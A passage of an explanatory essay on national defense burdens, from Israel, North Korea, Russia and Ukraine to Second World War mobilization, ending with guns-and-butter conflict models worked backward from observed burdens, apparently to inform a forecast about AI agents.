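The burden then fell for several reasons. Egypt, Israel's strongest enemy, had signed a peace treaty in 1979. A stabilization program cut government spending in 1985, and over the following decades the economy grew much faster than the military budget. The burden was about 8 percent by 2000 and 5.2 percent by 2016. SIPRI figures imply that military spending rose about 12 percent in real terms between 2016 and 2022. The economy grew about twice as much, so the burden fell to roughly 4.5 percent.

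Military spending then nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, as Israel fought in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria and waged a 12-day war with Iran. The burden in 2025 was 7.8 percent of GDP, about a quarter of its peak in the 1970s. The United States also provided $3.8 billion in military aid that year. SIPRI's rules imply that it counts this aid only toward the American total. If so, including it would raise Israel's burden to about 8.4 percent.

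### North Korea

North Korea never signed a peace treaty after the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, and it faces South Korea and the United States across a fortified border. Its government says defense takes around 16 percent of the state budget, but doesn't publish the accounts outsiders would need to check this or convert it into a share of economic output.

The best-known estimates come from the US State Department, whose reports on world military expenditures put North Korea's burden at roughly a fifth to a quarter of output in the 2000s and 2010s. Both the spending and output figures are uncertain. South Korea's central bank estimates North Korean output by taking quantities of goods from intelligence and other sources and valuing them at South Korean prices. Published estimates of output differ by about as much as $16 billion and $30 billion do, and military spending of $4 billion would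 be 25 percent of the smaller figure but only 13 percent of the larger.

The number of soldiers provides a rough check. North Korea has about 1.2 million people in its armed forces, or perhaps 8 percent of its workers. If each soldier costs as much as an average worker produces, the burden is 8 percent of output. If each costs three times as much, the burden is 24 percent, which is conceivable for a state that also builds nuclear weapons and missiles. Soldiers spend part of their time working on farms and building sites, so some of this cost is civilian.

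North Korea maintains its forces mainly by controlling labor and supplies directly. Conscripts can serve for up to about a decade, and the government gives the military priority even though many people are short of food. Trade with China and, more recently, arms sales to Russia bring in fuel and foreign currency. The country has remained heavily armed since the 1950s, so the duration of its high defense burden is much more certain than the size.

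### Algeria, Saudi Arabia and Russia in 2025

Algeria's burden of 8.8 percent was the second highest that SIPRI recorded in 2025, after Ukraine's. Algeria's burden was 5.7 percent in 2016, and its military spending rose by 89 percent in real terms between those years. SIPRI attributes most of this spending to Algeria's rivalry with Morocco, especially over Western Sahara, although Algeria spends four times as much on its military as Morocco. Oil and gas revenue funds a large part of the Algerian budget, so the government can buy weapons without taxing its citizens as heavily as most other governments would have to.

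Saudi Arabia, which also relies on oil, spent 6.5 percent of GDP in 2025, down from 9.2 percent in 2016, when it was fighting in Yemen and oil was cheap. The burden fell even though real military spending was 12 percent higher in 2025. Oil exporters' burdens can swing widely because the price of oil affects both government revenue and GDP.

Russia spent an estimated 7.5 percent of GDP, up from 5.4 percent in 2016. The military took 20 percent of government spending, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for Russia. Russia is fighting a large war in Ukraine, but it hasn't mobilized its whole economy. Ukraine's burden, by comparison, is 40 percent. Since a partial call-up in 2022, Russia has recruited mainly by offering high pay, and it has turned to large numbers of drones and other cheap weapons to limit costs. Oil and gas revenue, higher taxes and borrowing have paid for the war while most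 civilian businesses continue to operate. Russia has kept up this effort for under four years, which is too short to tell whether such a burden could last for decades.

Two smaller rivals, Azerbaijan and Armenia, spent 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Outside Ukraine, no state for which SIPRI has figures reached 10 percent.

### Growth and consumption

Whether a high burden slows growth depends on whether a state cuts consumption or investment to pay for it, a distinction Harrison draws. Suppose an economy consumes 72 percent of its output, invests 25 percent and spends the other 3 percent on the military. If it raises the military share to 13 percent entirely at the expense of consumption, people consume about 14 percent less than they would have. Investment is unchanged, so the economy grows at its old rate.

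If the ten points come from investment, the economy builds fewer machines and buildings. Growth slows for some years and then returns to its old rate, but output stays permanently below its old path. In the economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, when a third of income goes to the owners of capital, long-run output varies with the square root of the share invested. Cutting that share from 25 to 15 percent therefore leaves output about 23 percent below its old path, and consumption falls in the same proportion. People eventually consume less than they would have if the ten points had come from consumption.

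Statistical comparisons between countries provide little support for the historian Paul Kennedy's conclusion that excessive military spending typically leads great powers into economic decline. In the studies that Harrison surveys, higher military spending goes with slightly faster growth, slightly slower growth or no clear difference, and sometimes the direction depends on how rich the country is. In one result, growth rises with military spending when spending is low and falls with it when spending is high.

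Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. A recession raises the burden by shrinking output, which can make military spending look like the cause of the slump. A threat of invasion may both scare off investors and lead the government to arm, so low investment and high military spending can appear together without one causing the other. Fast-growing countries can afford larger armies, which makes military spending look better for growth than it is. In Israel after 1973, growth slowed sharply while the burden was at its peak, but the world price of oil had also quadrupled and the country had just fought a costly war. When the burden fell after 1985, the government was also bringing inflation under control.

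In the Soviet case, too, nobody has isolated how much of the slowdown in industrial growth the military caused. The CIA believed that the military took many of the country's best scientists, engineers and managers. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, describes agency papers from 1964 and 1983 that listed the military's demands among the reasons for the slowdown. The 1983 paper also listed shortages of raw materials, slower growth in energy supplies and bottlenecks on the railways.

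Harrison considers a more dramatic explanation, based on a model by Murray Wolfson, in which the arms race broke the Soviet economy. The state needs enough investment to replace worn-out equipment, enough consumption to keep people loyal and working, and enough arms to deter the United States. If the American economy grows faster and its military spending grows with it, the Soviet economy eventually can't meet all three needs. Harrison objects that such minimums are rarely sharp, because people and factories can usually get by on somewhat less. Gorbachev also cut the military's share in the late 1980s to make room for investment and consumption, yet the economy began to collapse in 1990 anyway. The military burden could have done lasting harm before then, but the timing doesn't support the simple claim that arms spending bankrupted the country. Harrison writes of the burden, "We suppose it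 must have mattered but we are still not sure how".

### Why the United States did not become one

In the mid-1980s, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent 15 to 17 percent of its output on defense, while the Pentagon's budget was 6.7 percent of American output. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) examines why the United States did not build a far more powerful government to fight the Cold War. It covers how the country obtained money, soldiers, weapons, military research and support from industry, mainly between 1945 and 1961. In each area, policymakers rejected a realistic alternative that would have demanded more from society.

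Friedberg argues that American institutions and ideas both worked against a stronger state. The division of power between the president and Congress gave opponents many chances to block ambitious plans. Many Americans, including some of the highest officials, also distrusted central government, and those officials restrained themselves when leaders elsewhere might have taken more power. Interest groups that resisted taxes or controls for their own reasons had more influence when they could present their opponents as enemies of limited government.

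The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested a simpler reason that the United States did not become a garrison state, which is that nuclear weapons let even a weak government deter an attack. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons did not dictate one strategy, since influential Americans proposed strategies that would have required much more effort, and the Soviet Union built a huge conventional army as well as a nuclear arsenal. Some historians argue that the United States did become a garrison state. The Claremont Review of Books describes this view as common academic wisdom and cites Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* as an influential example. Friedberg agrees that the American state grew, but argues that it remained much smaller than many influential people thought survival would require.

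Friedberg's theory explains the form of the American effort better than it explains the gap between the two burdens. With an economy about twice as large, the United States could match Soviet spending at half the share of output. Resistance to government power helps explain why it did not spend 10 or 15 percent of output for decades, though it could have afforded to. Friedberg also believes that this restraint kept the American economy healthy and helped the country outlast the Soviet Union. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because the evidence on how military spending affects growth is weak.

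### The highest burdens that have lasted

A state that reaches a high burden may not be able to hold it for decades. Germany and Japan each spent more than a fifth of their output on the military in 1939, but their burdens soon rose much further in total war.

Israel provides the best evidence of a sustained high burden. It spent more than a tenth of its output on defense from the late 1960s until about 1990, and around a fifth or more for roughly a decade of that period, with a great deal of American help. The Soviet Union probably spent 10 to 15 percent for at least two decades without a comparable patron, though the lowest serious estimates are nearer 8 percent. Both governments later reduced their burdens, so neither case shows the most a state could bear.

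Good historical evidence therefore exists for burdens of 10 to 15 percent lasting a generation. The evidence for 20 to 25 percent over several decades comes almost entirely from North Korea, where outsiders have to estimate both military spending and output.

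## Total war: from a quarter to three quarters of output

The best evidence on total war comes from six great powers of the Second World War. Their defense burdens peaked between 1941 and 1944, at 23 to 76 percent of output. The table gives Harrison's figures, which use constant prices for the Soviet Union and current prices for the other five.

| Country | Burden in 1939 | Peak burden | Year of peak | Largest rise in two years | Measure of output |
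|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 22% | 76% | 1944 | 43 points (1942–44) | GDP |
| Germany | 23% | 70% | 1943 | 29 points (1939–41) | Gross national product |
| Soviet Union | 17% (1940) | 61% | 1942–43 | 44 points (1940–42) | Gross national product |
| Britain | 15% | 55% | 1943 | 38 points (1939–41) | Net national expenditure |
| United States | 1% | 42% | 1943–44 | 31 points (1941–43) | Gross national product |
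| Italy | 8% | 23% | 1941 | 15 points (1939–41) | GDP |

Four of the six countries spent more than half of their output on the war, while the United States stayed below half and Italy far below it, so "about half" is a poor summary of total war's burden. Harrison has no German figure for 1944, but he thinks the burden probably reached three quarters of output before the economy collapsed.

The burdens aren't strictly comparable, because the measures of output differ. Gross national product includes investment that replaces worn-out equipment, and at market prices it also includes sales taxes. Harrison's *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988) leaves out both and puts four of the countries on a common basis. American war spending in 1944 then comes to 54 percent of output instead of 42. An earlier historian, Berenice Carroll, had compared a British burden of 64 percent, using net output,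 with an American burden of 42 percent, using gross output. More than half of that gap came from the difference in measurement.

### How quickly burdens rose

The Soviet Union shifted 44 percent of its output from civilian to military uses in two years. Japan shifted almost as much, but only between 1942 and 1944, when it was already losing the war.

The size of the rise depended partly on where a country started. Germany's was only 29 points because it had armed heavily in peacetime. It spent about a sixth of its national income on the military in 1938, compared with 7 percent in Britain and very little in the United States. The United States also had a lot of unused capacity. According to the historian Tassava, American unemployment fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944, so much of the war work went to people who would otherwise have had no job.

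The Soviet Union had no such reserve, since its workers were already fully employed, and it lost a large part of its territory to the German invasion in 1941. But the government had spread arms contracts across civilian factories before the war, which made those factories easier to convert. It also moved arms plants east, out of the German army's reach. Harrison finds that many people began converting factories without waiting for orders. By the end of 1941 arms production had multiplied, but shortages of steel, coal, electricity and food had become severe enough to threaten the war effort.

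American car manufacturers were slower to stop making cars because competitors might continue and take their customers. They completed the change only in 1942.

A state that can raise its defense burden by 30 or 40 percentage points in two years doesn't have to spend heavily in peacetime, provided it survives the opening attack. Britain survived, but France fell within weeks in 1940. Harrison argues that because Germany could choose when and where to attack, its opponents would have had to arm in peacetime on a far larger scale than Germany did to be sure of stopping it without a costly war.

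### Where the resources came from

A country whose economy is growing can arm without giving up much else. American GDP rose from $869 billion in 1939 to $1,499 billion in 1944, in 1990 prices. Combining Harrison's GDP figures with his constant-price burdens shows that output for civilian purposes fell by only about 4 percent over those years. Measured from 1941, when the economy had recovered further from the Depression, it fell by 15 percent. The same calculation gives a fall of 57 percent for Germany between 1939 and 1943, and 69 percent for the Soviet Union between 1940 and 1942. The calculation is rough and ignores imports, but it suggests that comparing the Soviet burden of 61 percent with the American peak of 45 percent at constant prices greatly understates how much more Soviet civilians gave up.

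Historians disagree about whether American households consumed less. Harrison's 1988 article reports that consumption rose throughout the war. In *The Economics of the Second World War*, a collection edited by Broadberry and Harrison, Price Fishback finds that consumption did not grow and that military spending crowded out private consumption and investment. Consumption is hard to measure partly because official prices stayed low while many goods became scarce or declined in quality, so dividing spending by those prices can overstate what people received.

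Governments also had to keep households from competing with the military for goods. The number of Americans who had to pay federal taxes rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and employers began deducting income tax from every paycheck. Tassava reports that taxes covered $137 billion of the war's $304 billion cost, or 45 percent. The government borrowed the rest, partly by selling war bonds to the public. A worker who put $25 into bonds had $25 less to spend on shoes, which left more leather and labor for army boots. Bond sales could divert materials and labor to the military in this way, but borrowing could not add to the supply available during the war.

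Price controls limited inflation to 3.5 percent a year between April 1942 and June 1946. Prices then rose at an annual rate of 28 percent over the next six months, so the controls had postponed some of the inflation.

Britain relied more on direct orders. It controlled where people worked, which factories got materials, most retail sales and all foreign trade. Officials judged investments by whether they would pay off before the war was likely to end. The United States never had to tell industrial workers where to work, but it did ration steel, aluminum and copper among manufacturers. By the middle of 1942 it had signed war contracts worth more than everything the country had produced in 1941. Later that year, civilian officials persuaded the military to reduce its demands, arguing that an all-out effort in 1943 would damage production in later years.

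By 1943, soldiers and workers in war-related industries made up 54 percent of the Soviet workforce, 45 percent of the British, 38 percent of the German and 35 percent of the American. Germany's share is surprisingly low for a country with such a high burden. Harrison attributes this partly to how the statistics classify industries, since a metalworking firm that switched from civilian goods to weapons stayed in the same category. He also thinks Germany spent too much on maintaining a very large army and too little on equipping it. By 1944 Germany was also using 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced laborers.

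### Borrowed and captured resources

Under Lend-Lease, the United States supplied weapons, food and other goods to its allies. It counted the military goods as its own military spending, and the recipients counted them again. Harrison therefore calculates two burdens for each country. One includes everything its war effort used, whatever the origin. The other includes only what came from the country's own output, which he estimates by subtracting net imports from military spending (or, for the United States, by including what it sent abroad). Some of the imports were civilian goods that freed domestic output for the war, so he treats the lower figure as a minimum and the higher one as a maximum.

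| Share of net national product, 1943 | Used in the country's war effort | Supplied from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 76% | 58% |
| Germany | 76% | 60% |
| Britain | 57% | 47% |
| United States | 47% | 53% |

Relative to national output, Britain used more resources for the war than the United States did but supplied less from its own production. The gap between resources used and resources supplied domestically was largest for the Soviet Union, where outside supplies met nearly a quarter of the war effort in 1943.

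Germany obtained its foreign supplies mostly by conquest. It took 30 to 40 percent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe. These figures suggest roughly how much a conqueror can extract from an industrial economy, and so what a state might spend heavily to avoid. Still, Hein Klemann, in an essay in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, finds that the occupied economies covered less than 30 percent of Germany's war spending, though together they were about twice the size of Germany's economy.

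### What set the ceiling

People's subsistence needs limit how much output the military can take, especially in poor countries. This limit is only approximate, because military spending already includes soldiers' food and clothing.

Italy never spent more than 23 percent of its output on the war. It produced $3,244 per person in 1938, so if the subsistence floor were $1,000, it could have spent more than two thirds. Something other than subsistence must have stopped it. The Soviet Union, the poorest of the six at $2,150 per person, reached 61 percent even though its output had shrunk, partly by letting people fall below the floor. It was the only warring power to suffer mass starvation, according to Broadberry and Harrison's summary of work by Cormac Ó Gráda.

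A war economy can break down long before it reaches the subsistence limit if food stops reaching the towns. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) describes how this happened in poorer countries during the First World War. The army took young men and horses from the farms. Factories switched from cloth and tools to weapons and uniforms, so peasants could buy little with the money they got for their grain, and they kept more of the harvest for their families and animals. Governments then made things worse by setting low purchase prices to save money. Towns went hungry even though the country still had enough food overall. British and American farmers, who were used to producing for the market, received higher prices and grew more.

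Harrison also tests whether richer countries mobilized faster, using 14 cases from the two world wars. He measures how much government or military spending rose as a share of output in the first full year of war. He estimates that doubling prewar income per head adds about 19 percentage points to the rise, while being an ocean away from the fighting reduces it by about 18. His model explains more than four fifths of the variation, but it includes a term that applies only to the Soviet Union, which guarantees a perfect fit for that country. Without that term, the model explains about 43 percent of the variation, and the effect of income is no longer statistically significant. Harrison has good historical reasons for treating the Soviet Union as an exception, but with so few cases the result depends heavily on that choice.

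Access to trade could matter as much as income. Britain relied on imported food and fuel, but the Allied navies kept its sea routes open, and by 1944 almost 40 percent of its armaments came from overseas. Italy also depended on imported fuel and materials, and the Allied blockade cut off much of its supply.

Labor imposed another limit, because a bigger army needs more people to equip and feed it. Britain seems to have been able to sustain at most one soldier for every three civilian workers, one of them in the arms industries. At that ratio, half the workforce is fighting or making weapons, slightly more than Britain's actual 45 percent. Churchill capped the army at two million in March 1941 to keep it from taking too many workers from industry. In 1941 and 1942 the Soviet army sometimes drafted skilled arms workers at critical moments, which gave it more soldiers but fewer weapons.

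Not every country spent as much as it could. Harrison points out that on the eastern front, where the German and Soviet economies were of similar size, a side that mobilized a much smaller share than the other would have lost. The United States economy was so large that it could overwhelm its enemies while spending a smaller share than they did. The Soviet peak is therefore closer to the most a country could bear than the American peak of 42 percent, which was roughly what the United States chose to spend.

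### Why the Soviet economy held and Japan's collapsed

Japan's income per head in 1938 was $2,356, slightly above the Soviet Union's. The Soviet burden stayed at its peak for two years, then fell to 53 percent in 1944 as output recovered. Japan's burden was still 33 percent in 1942 and 43 percent in 1943, then jumped to 76 percent in 1944. Japan's GDP fell by nearly a quarter in 1945. Because the Japanese figures are at current prices, some of the 1944 jump may reflect changes in the relative price of weapons.

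The Soviet Union had almost everything it needed within its own borders, while Japan depended on imports that its enemies could sink. Japan's government centralized control of the economy, but this could not replace missing oil and coal. Japan's arms industry could still expand rapidly for a time. Tetsuji Okazaki, writing in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, attributes the surge in aircraft production at one Mitsubishi plant to a growing network of parts suppliers. Bombing and an earthquake then destroyed the network, and production collapsed.

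The Soviet state also had more control over food. Before the war, Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms, causing enormous suffering and loss of life, and these farms made it hard for peasants to withhold grain. Russian peasants had fed themselves first in the First World War, but in the Second they got what was left after the army and the war workers had been fed.

Allied aid also helped the Soviet economy sustain a very high war burden, and may have supplied the equivalent of a sixth of Soviet national product in 1943 and 1944. In 1942, before most of the aid arrived, the Soviet Union devoted up to two thirds of its net product to the war from its own resources. Harrison doubts that it could have kept this up for more than a year, and considers the fall to 58 percent in 1943 necessary for the war effort to continue.

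Japan was under blockade and heavy bombing when it collapsed, so its collapse doesn't prove that a burden of 76 percent is unsustainable in itself. Germany collapsed under similar pressure, with armies invading from both sides. No country has tried to sustain a burden of 70 percent or more without an enemy attacking its economy.

### The First World War and the era of mass armies

Broadberry and Harrison estimate that the major economies devoted 30 to 60 percent of national income to the First World War and 50 to 70 percent to the Second. Italy was well below the second range, and Japan's peak was above it. They believe both wars reached the limit of what a modern economy could sustain at the time.

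During the First World War, the same share of output often meant fewer resources than before it, because many economies shrank, though the British and American economies grew. German and Austrian output was 20 to 25 percent below its prewar level for much of the war. By one estimate, the Ottoman economy had shrunk by 30 to 40 percent by 1918.

According to Harrison, defense burdens above half of output were probably impossible before 1914. Most economies still depended on subsistence farming, as they had in early modern times, and governments lacked cheap ways to count, tax and direct the population until they had telegraphs, typewriters and literate citizens. He suggests that economic mobilization has mattered less since 1945, because nuclear weapons can give a small rich country or a large poor one devastating force for a few billion dollars.

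Broadberry and Harrison cite research that dates the era of mass warfare from 1859, when railways first moved an army of a hundred thousand, to the 1970s, when precision-guided missiles made such armies easy targets. If that is right, the highest burdens on record belong to a particular stage of military technology, and actors with other weapons might never approach them. The war in Ukraine is a reason to doubt this, since large armies have fought there for years despite precision missiles, and one side's burden is again at a level the United States reached only in 1943.

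### Ukraine in 2025

SIPRI estimates that Ukraine spent $84.1 billion on its military in 2025, which was 40 percent of its GDP and 63 percent of government spending. The government revised its budget twice that year and added $17.7 billion for ammunition, arms production and personnel. Russia spent more than twice as much as Ukraine, but its economy is about twelve times as large.

Foreign governments provided $52.2 billion to support Ukraine's state budget. This is a little more than the Ukrainian government's entire non-military spending, which was about $49 billion, calculated from SIPRI's percentages. The largest part, $37.9 billion, was loans that are supposed to be repaid from the interest on frozen Russian assets. Budget support can pay teachers and pensioners, which frees Ukraine's own taxes for the army. The army's spending still counts as Ukrainian, so the burden of 40 percent includes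 a good deal of spending that Ukraine could not have afforded alone.

Subtracting all of the budget support from military spending leaves $31.9 billion, or about 15 percent of GDP. Harrison makes a similar calculation of what a country supplies from its own output, but he subtracts net imports instead of financial aid. The 15 percent figure is too low as an estimate of Ukraine's own effort, because without the aid Ukraine would presumably have cut civilian services, raised taxes or borrowed more, as well as cutting military spending.

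Military aid, by contrast, makes Ukraine's burden look smaller. SIPRI counts aid as the donor's spending, so shells that another government buys for Ukraine don't appear in Ukraine's burden. SIPRI's estimate of aid also excludes the value of weapons donated from existing stocks, although it includes the cost of replacing them. Ukraine's army therefore used resources worth more than 40 percent of GDP. Ukraine's GDP was about $210 billion, so every $10 billion of donated equipment would add nearly 5 percentage points.

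Ukraine itself therefore paid less than the 40 percent figure, although its defense required more. The right figure for a forecast about AI agents depends on whether an agent under attack could expect help from others.

### Spending and destruction

Defense burdens leave out what the enemy destroys, and for some countries this was a large part of the cost of war. Harrison estimates that the Soviet Union lost 18 to 19 percent of its human assets, mainly through deaths, and a quarter of its physical wealth. Japan also lost a quarter of its physical wealth, but only 6 percent of its human assets. War deaths came to 9 percent of Germany's prewar population, and the area that Britain and the United States later occupied lost 17 percent of its industrial capital. Britain lost 5 percent of its physical wealth and the United States practically none.

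These losses can't be added to a defense burden, because they are shares of wealth built up over many years, while a defense burden is a share of one year's output. If a country's wealth equals three years of output, a quarter of that wealth equals nine months of output. The Soviet Union bore that kind of loss in addition to spending more than half of its output on the war for three years in a row.

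Harrison's figures for destruction also exclude wartime investment, which sometimes exceeded the damage. Germany, Italy and Japan ended the war with at least as much industrial capital as they had before it. Houses, vehicles and ships were slower to recover.

Countries also lose output they would otherwise have produced. France's GDP fell from $199 billion in 1939 to $93 billion in 1944, under German occupation. Italy's fell by about two fifths between 1939 and 1945. GDP understates the loss to civilians during a war, because it includes the full value of a tank destroyed within a week, just as it includes the full value of a tractor.

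Most of the defeated countries made up their losses within a generation. In 1950 output per person was 20 percent below its 1938 level in Japan and 16 percent below in Germany, but by 1973 both countries were far above their prewar levels and had overtaken Britain or come close to it. The Soviet Union won the war, but by 1950 it had at best returned to its prewar rate of growth, without having made up the output it had lost.

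## What models of conflict predict and what observed burdens imply

Defense burdens have varied so widely that a forecast needs some explanation of what makes them high or low. Economists' guns-and-butter models provide one by calculating how much a self-interested actor would spend on guns, given how much of its output rivals could take and how much guns help in taking it. We can also solve the same formulas in reverse, starting from an observed burden to find the conditions under which it would have been a sensible choice.

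### Dividing output by force

Suppose two identical actors each have one unit of resources. Each spends a share g on guns and uses the rest to produce 1 − g units of butter. A fraction σ (sigma) of this butter is insecure, meaning that a rival could take it by force or by threatening force. The rest, which may be most of it, is safe. The insecure butter of both actors forms a pool, and their guns determine how much of it each gets.

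A contest success function turns each side's guns into its share of the pool. In the most widely used version, the first actor's share is

g₁^m / (g₁^m + g₂^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive conflict is. Two sides with equal guns get half each, whatever m is. A side with twice as many guns as its rival gets two thirds of the pool if m is 1, four fifths if m is 2, and only about 52 percent if m is 0.1. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. If m is infinite, the side with slightly more guns takes everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that a classic set of equations for military combat assumes this.

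The formula can describe war or an armed peace. In a war, the share is a side's chance of winning the whole pool. In peace, it is the portion the side can get by bargaining, because both sides know what would happen if they fought. An actor that doesn't mind risk values a 60 percent chance of the whole pool the same as 60 percent of the pool for certain, so it arms equally in both cases, as long as fighting destroys nothing.

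### How much each side arms

The first actor ends up with its secure butter plus its share of the pool:

(1 − σ)(1 − g₁) + [its share] × σ(2 − g₁ − g₂)

Each actor chooses how many guns to have, taking the other's number as given. The outcome is an equilibrium if neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

When both hold the same amount g, a small increase in one side's guns raises its share of the pool by m/(4g) per unit spent. The pool contains 2σ(1 − g), so the benefit per unit is σm(1 − g)/(2g). The cost is the butter that the actor no longer produces. It would have kept all of the secure part of that butter, 1 − σ, and half of the insecure part, σ/2, which add up to (2 − σ)/2. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives

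g / (1 − g) = σm / (2 − σ)

The left side, the ratio of guns to butter, rises with both insecurity and decisiveness. If m is 1, the formula simplifies to g = σ/2, so each actor's burden is half its insecure share.

For example, if half of all output is insecure and m is 1, each actor spends 0.25 on guns and consumes 0.75. If one of them raises its spending to 0.30, its share of the pool grows, but the pool and its secure butter both shrink, and its total falls to about 0.745. If it instead cuts its spending from 0.25 to 0.20, its total falls to about 0.744. If both disarmed, each would consume 1. But an actor that disarmed alone would lose its share of the pool and be left with 0.5, so neither disarms.

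This formula combines two published versions. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, the actors contest all output, and each spends m/(m + 1) of its resources on guns, or half when m is 1. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) keeps m at 1 but makes part of the output secure. Each side's guns then equal a quarter of the insecure share, σ, multiplied by the two sides' combined resources, or σ/2 when each side has one unit of resources.

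### Working backward from observed burdens

The table applies the formula to historical defense burdens. The third column assumes m is 1 and gives the insecure share of output that would justify each burden. The last column assumes all output is insecure and gives the value of m that would justify the same burden. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the calculation treats every country as if it faced a single, identical rival.

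| Burden | Where it occurred | Insecure share if m = 1 | m if all output is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | World, 2025 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 7.5% | Russia, 2025 | 15% | 0.08 |
| 15% | Soviet Union, 1980 (CIA estimate) | 30% | 0.18 |
| 40% | Ukraine, 2025 | 80% | 0.67 |
| 61% | Soviet Union, 1942–43 | None is high enough | 1.56 |
| 70% | Germany, 1943 | None is high enough | 2.33 |
| 76% | Japan, 1944 | None is high enough | 3.17 |

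With m at 1, even complete insecurity justifies a burden of only 50 percent. Explaining the three highest burdens therefore requires either a more decisive form of conflict or a factor that this simple model omits.

The insecure share in the third column must include more than the output an enemy could carry off. The American burden rose from 1 percent in 1939 to 42 percent in 1943, which would mean the insecure share rose from 2 percent to 84 percent in four years. American factories did not become that much easier to seize. The likelihood of a major war changed, and once the country was fighting, so did what its leaders thought they would lose in a defeat.

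Multiplying σ by the chance that a contest happens adds the first of these changes to the model. An actor with half of its output at risk, but only a one in ten chance of a contest, arms as though 5 percent of its output were insecure. A low peacetime burden could therefore mean that little is at stake, or that much is at stake but nobody is likely to try to take it.

### Many explanations for one burden

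A single burden is not enough to determine both σ and m, a difficulty economists call an identification problem. The world's burden of 2.5 percent fits an insecure share of 5 percent with m at 1, but it fits an insecure share of 50 percent with m at 0.077 equally well. In the second case, conflict is so indecisive that doubling one's guns raises one's share of the pool from 50 percent to only 51.3 percent.

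If new weapons made conflict decisive enough that m was 1 under both explanations, the burden would stay at 2.5 percent under the first and rise to 25 percent under the second. We could not tell from the historical burden alone which to expect.

Separate evidence about the insecure share or m would help. If 35 percent of output were always insecure, roughly the share that Germany took from occupied France, the Netherlands and Norway, a burden of 2.5 percent would imply that m is about 0.12. But if the chance of such a contest were only one in seven, the effective insecure share would be 5 percent and m would again be 1. Estimating m this way therefore requires knowing the probability of war as well as the share of output a conqueror could take.

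Direct evidence on m is scarce. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe work by Jia in which each side's guns are multiplied by a random factor, and the side with the larger result wins. Under this interpretation, a higher m means that luck matters less. In principle, one could estimate m by comparing the forces on each side with the results of many battles. But the outcome of a war also depends on allies, geography and morale. States that expect to lose badly also often give in without fighting, so the battles that take place are not a random sample.

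Even the general shape of the contest success function is uncertain. The version used so far depends on the ratio of one side's guns to the other's. An actor with no guns loses everything in the pool to a rival with any, so if both have none, the first to buy a single gun gets everything. Complete disarmament therefore can't be an equilibrium.

Hirshleifer compares the ratio version with one that depends on the difference between the two sides' guns. In the difference version, a side that adds a few guns when neither has any gains only a small advantage. In his example, two sides contest a prize worth 100 and neither arms, so each expects to get 50. In the ratio version with m at 1, each side spends 25 on guns for the same prize and expects to net 25.

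One side may also choose not to arm. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 on guns and gets 93 percent of the prize, while the second spends nothing and still gets about 7 percent. He thinks the ratio version suits an open battlefield where both sides are well informed, and the difference version suits conflicts in which the loser can find refuge and the winner gets tired or distracted. Conflicts between states are often of the second kind, so some low burdens may reflect the difference version more than a low σ or m.

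### A limit that holds for any m

In the symmetric equilibrium, a rational actor will not spend more on protection than it stands to lose without any, so g cannot exceed σ. This holds for any value of m and whichever version is correct. An actor can always spend nothing on guns, produce one unit of butter and keep the secure part, 1 − σ. In equilibrium it consumes 1 − g, so if g exceeded σ, it would be better off disarming.

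If 10 percent of output is insecure, the equilibrium burden can't exceed 10 percent, however decisive conflict becomes. The earlier formula can give a burden above this limit if m is large and σ is small. With 5 percent of output insecure, it does so when m is above about 2.05. The formula then no longer describes an equilibrium, because each actor would prefer to disarm. The actors may instead vary their spending unpredictably, but their average burden still can't exceed σ.

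The limit also gives a minimum for σ when the burden is known. If Ukraine's burden of 40 percent is a reasonable response to the invasion, at least 40 percent of what Ukrainians value must be at risk. That is a weaker conclusion than the 80 percent in the table, but it needs no assumption about m.

The limit may not hold in a year of total war, for two reasons. People fight to protect their lives and independence as well as their output, so the loss they fear may exceed GDP. Defeat can also reduce output for many years. A country that would lose 10 percent of its output every year for two decades might sensibly spend 50 percent for two years to prevent it. Its spending would exceed the insecure share in those two years but not over the whole period. This could explain burdens above half of output without a high value of m, and it means the limit is more useful for a long-run average than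 for a wartime peak.

### More than two rivals

Suppose instead that n identical actors all contest one pool, and each actor's share is its own g^m divided by the sum of everyone's. The same reasoning gives

g / (1 − g) = σm(n − 1) / [n(1 − σ) + σ]

If m is 1, this becomes g = σ(n − 1)/n. With all output insecure, two actors spend 50 percent on guns, three spend 67 percent and ten spend 90 percent. Burdens rise with the number of actors because each actor's own output makes up a smaller share of the pool. When one of ten actors shifts resources from butter to guns, it bears only a tenth of the resulting loss to the pool.

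This effect is limited when most output is secure. If only 5 percent of output is insecure, going from two actors to ten raises the burden from 2.5 to 4.5 percent, and adding more actors cannot raise it above 5 percent.

A larger number of rivals could also explain the highest burdens. With three actors and m at 1, an insecure share of about 92 percent would produce the Soviet Union's 61 percent burden. But only actors that contest the same output count as rivals, so the world's nearly 200 states do not form one pool. Mongolia and Portugal, for example, have nothing to fight over with each other.

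Alliances reduce the number further. During the Second World War, the main powers fought in two coalitions whose members mostly did not arm against their own allies. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that conflict is generally less severe when competitors form groups than when everyone competes alone, even if group members must later fight over their winnings.

### Unequal actors

The formulas assume that actors are identical, but rivals usually differ in size. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, two unequal actors spend the same amount on guns as long as the poorer one can afford it. Suppose one has 1.5 units of resources, the other has 0.5, and half of their output is insecure. Each spends 0.25 on guns, which is 17 percent of the richer actor's resources and 50 percent of the poorer one's. The poorer actor spends a larger share because it has less output to lose and can gain more of its rival's.

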